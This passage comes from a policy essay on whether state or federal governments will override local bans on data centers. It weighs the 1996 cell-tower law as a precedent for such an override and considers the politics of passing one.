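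Landowners also have less to complain about. Unlike a mineral owner under a fracking ban, someone who can't build a data center can usually still farm the land or build a warehouse on it. Developers, unlike gas drillers, can also move to a town that wants them. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project despite protests. Developers who can move have less need for the state to force a project on a reluctant town, although willing towns with enough power and water may become scarcer.

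Britschgi concludes that states are unlikely to override local restrictions on data centers. Housing developers have persuaded many legislatures to limit local zoning, because state politicians tend to favor growth more than town councils do. On data centers, he argues, states have sided with the towns. His forecast, from September, has held up so far. In May, New Hampshire defeated a bill like West Virginia's, and a growing number of governors, including former supporters of data centers, have issued orders restricting them.

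But he overstates how united the states are. None of the statewide pauses proposed in legislatures had become law by mid-June, and 38 states still offered data centers tax incentives. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, opposes blocking construction, according to News From The States (2026). Most states are leaving the decision to local governments. That is better for towns than an override, but it doesn't protect them from a future one.

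### The cell-tower law as a model

Britschgi notes that a federal override would have a precedent in the 1996 law on cell towers. Its limits on towns would fit data centers unevenly:

| Limit on towns | Cell towers | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by a deadline | 60 to 150 days, depending on the rules in force | Easy to copy; would shorten many pauses |
| Don't effectively prohibit service | A town without towers may have no signal | A distant data center can still serve the town |
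| Don't regulate what a federal standard covers | Federal limits on radio emissions | No comparable federal limits on noise or water use |
| Don't discriminate unreasonably | Between companies offering similar service | Could bar rules stricter than those for other industry |

Congress could easily copy the deadline, and it could also adopt the FCC's 2018 rule against construction moratoria. But a deadline only requires a town to decide, so the town can still say no. A town that expects a deadline might also adopt a ban in advance instead of a pause.

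The rule against prohibiting service would be much harder to adapt to data centers. A model trained in Texas works as well in Ohio, and even the data centers that run models for users can usually be some distance from them. Congress could justify a national rule by the total effect of many bans, much as the FCC argued that high fees in big cities held back 5G elsewhere. But it would need evidence that the bans are reducing the country's computing capacity and not just moving it, which the estimates of blocked and delayed projects don't provide.

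Existing federal law offers developers little help. A legal analysis on Mondaq lists possible challenges to state data center rules under the Telecommunications Act and the Constitution's protections for speech, property and contracts. The telecommunications claim looks weak because the act protects companies that provide telecommunications service, and most AI data centers don't provide it.

The politics also differ from 1996, when mobile phone companies offered a service that more and more people wanted in their own towns. Most Americans don't want a data center in their town, and Democrats will take over Guthrie's committee in January. A federal law specifically cancelling local data-center bans would be hard to pass. A deadline in a general permitting bill would be more likely to pass, because housing, energy and factory developers would also support it, and senators could vote for it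 without defending data centers.
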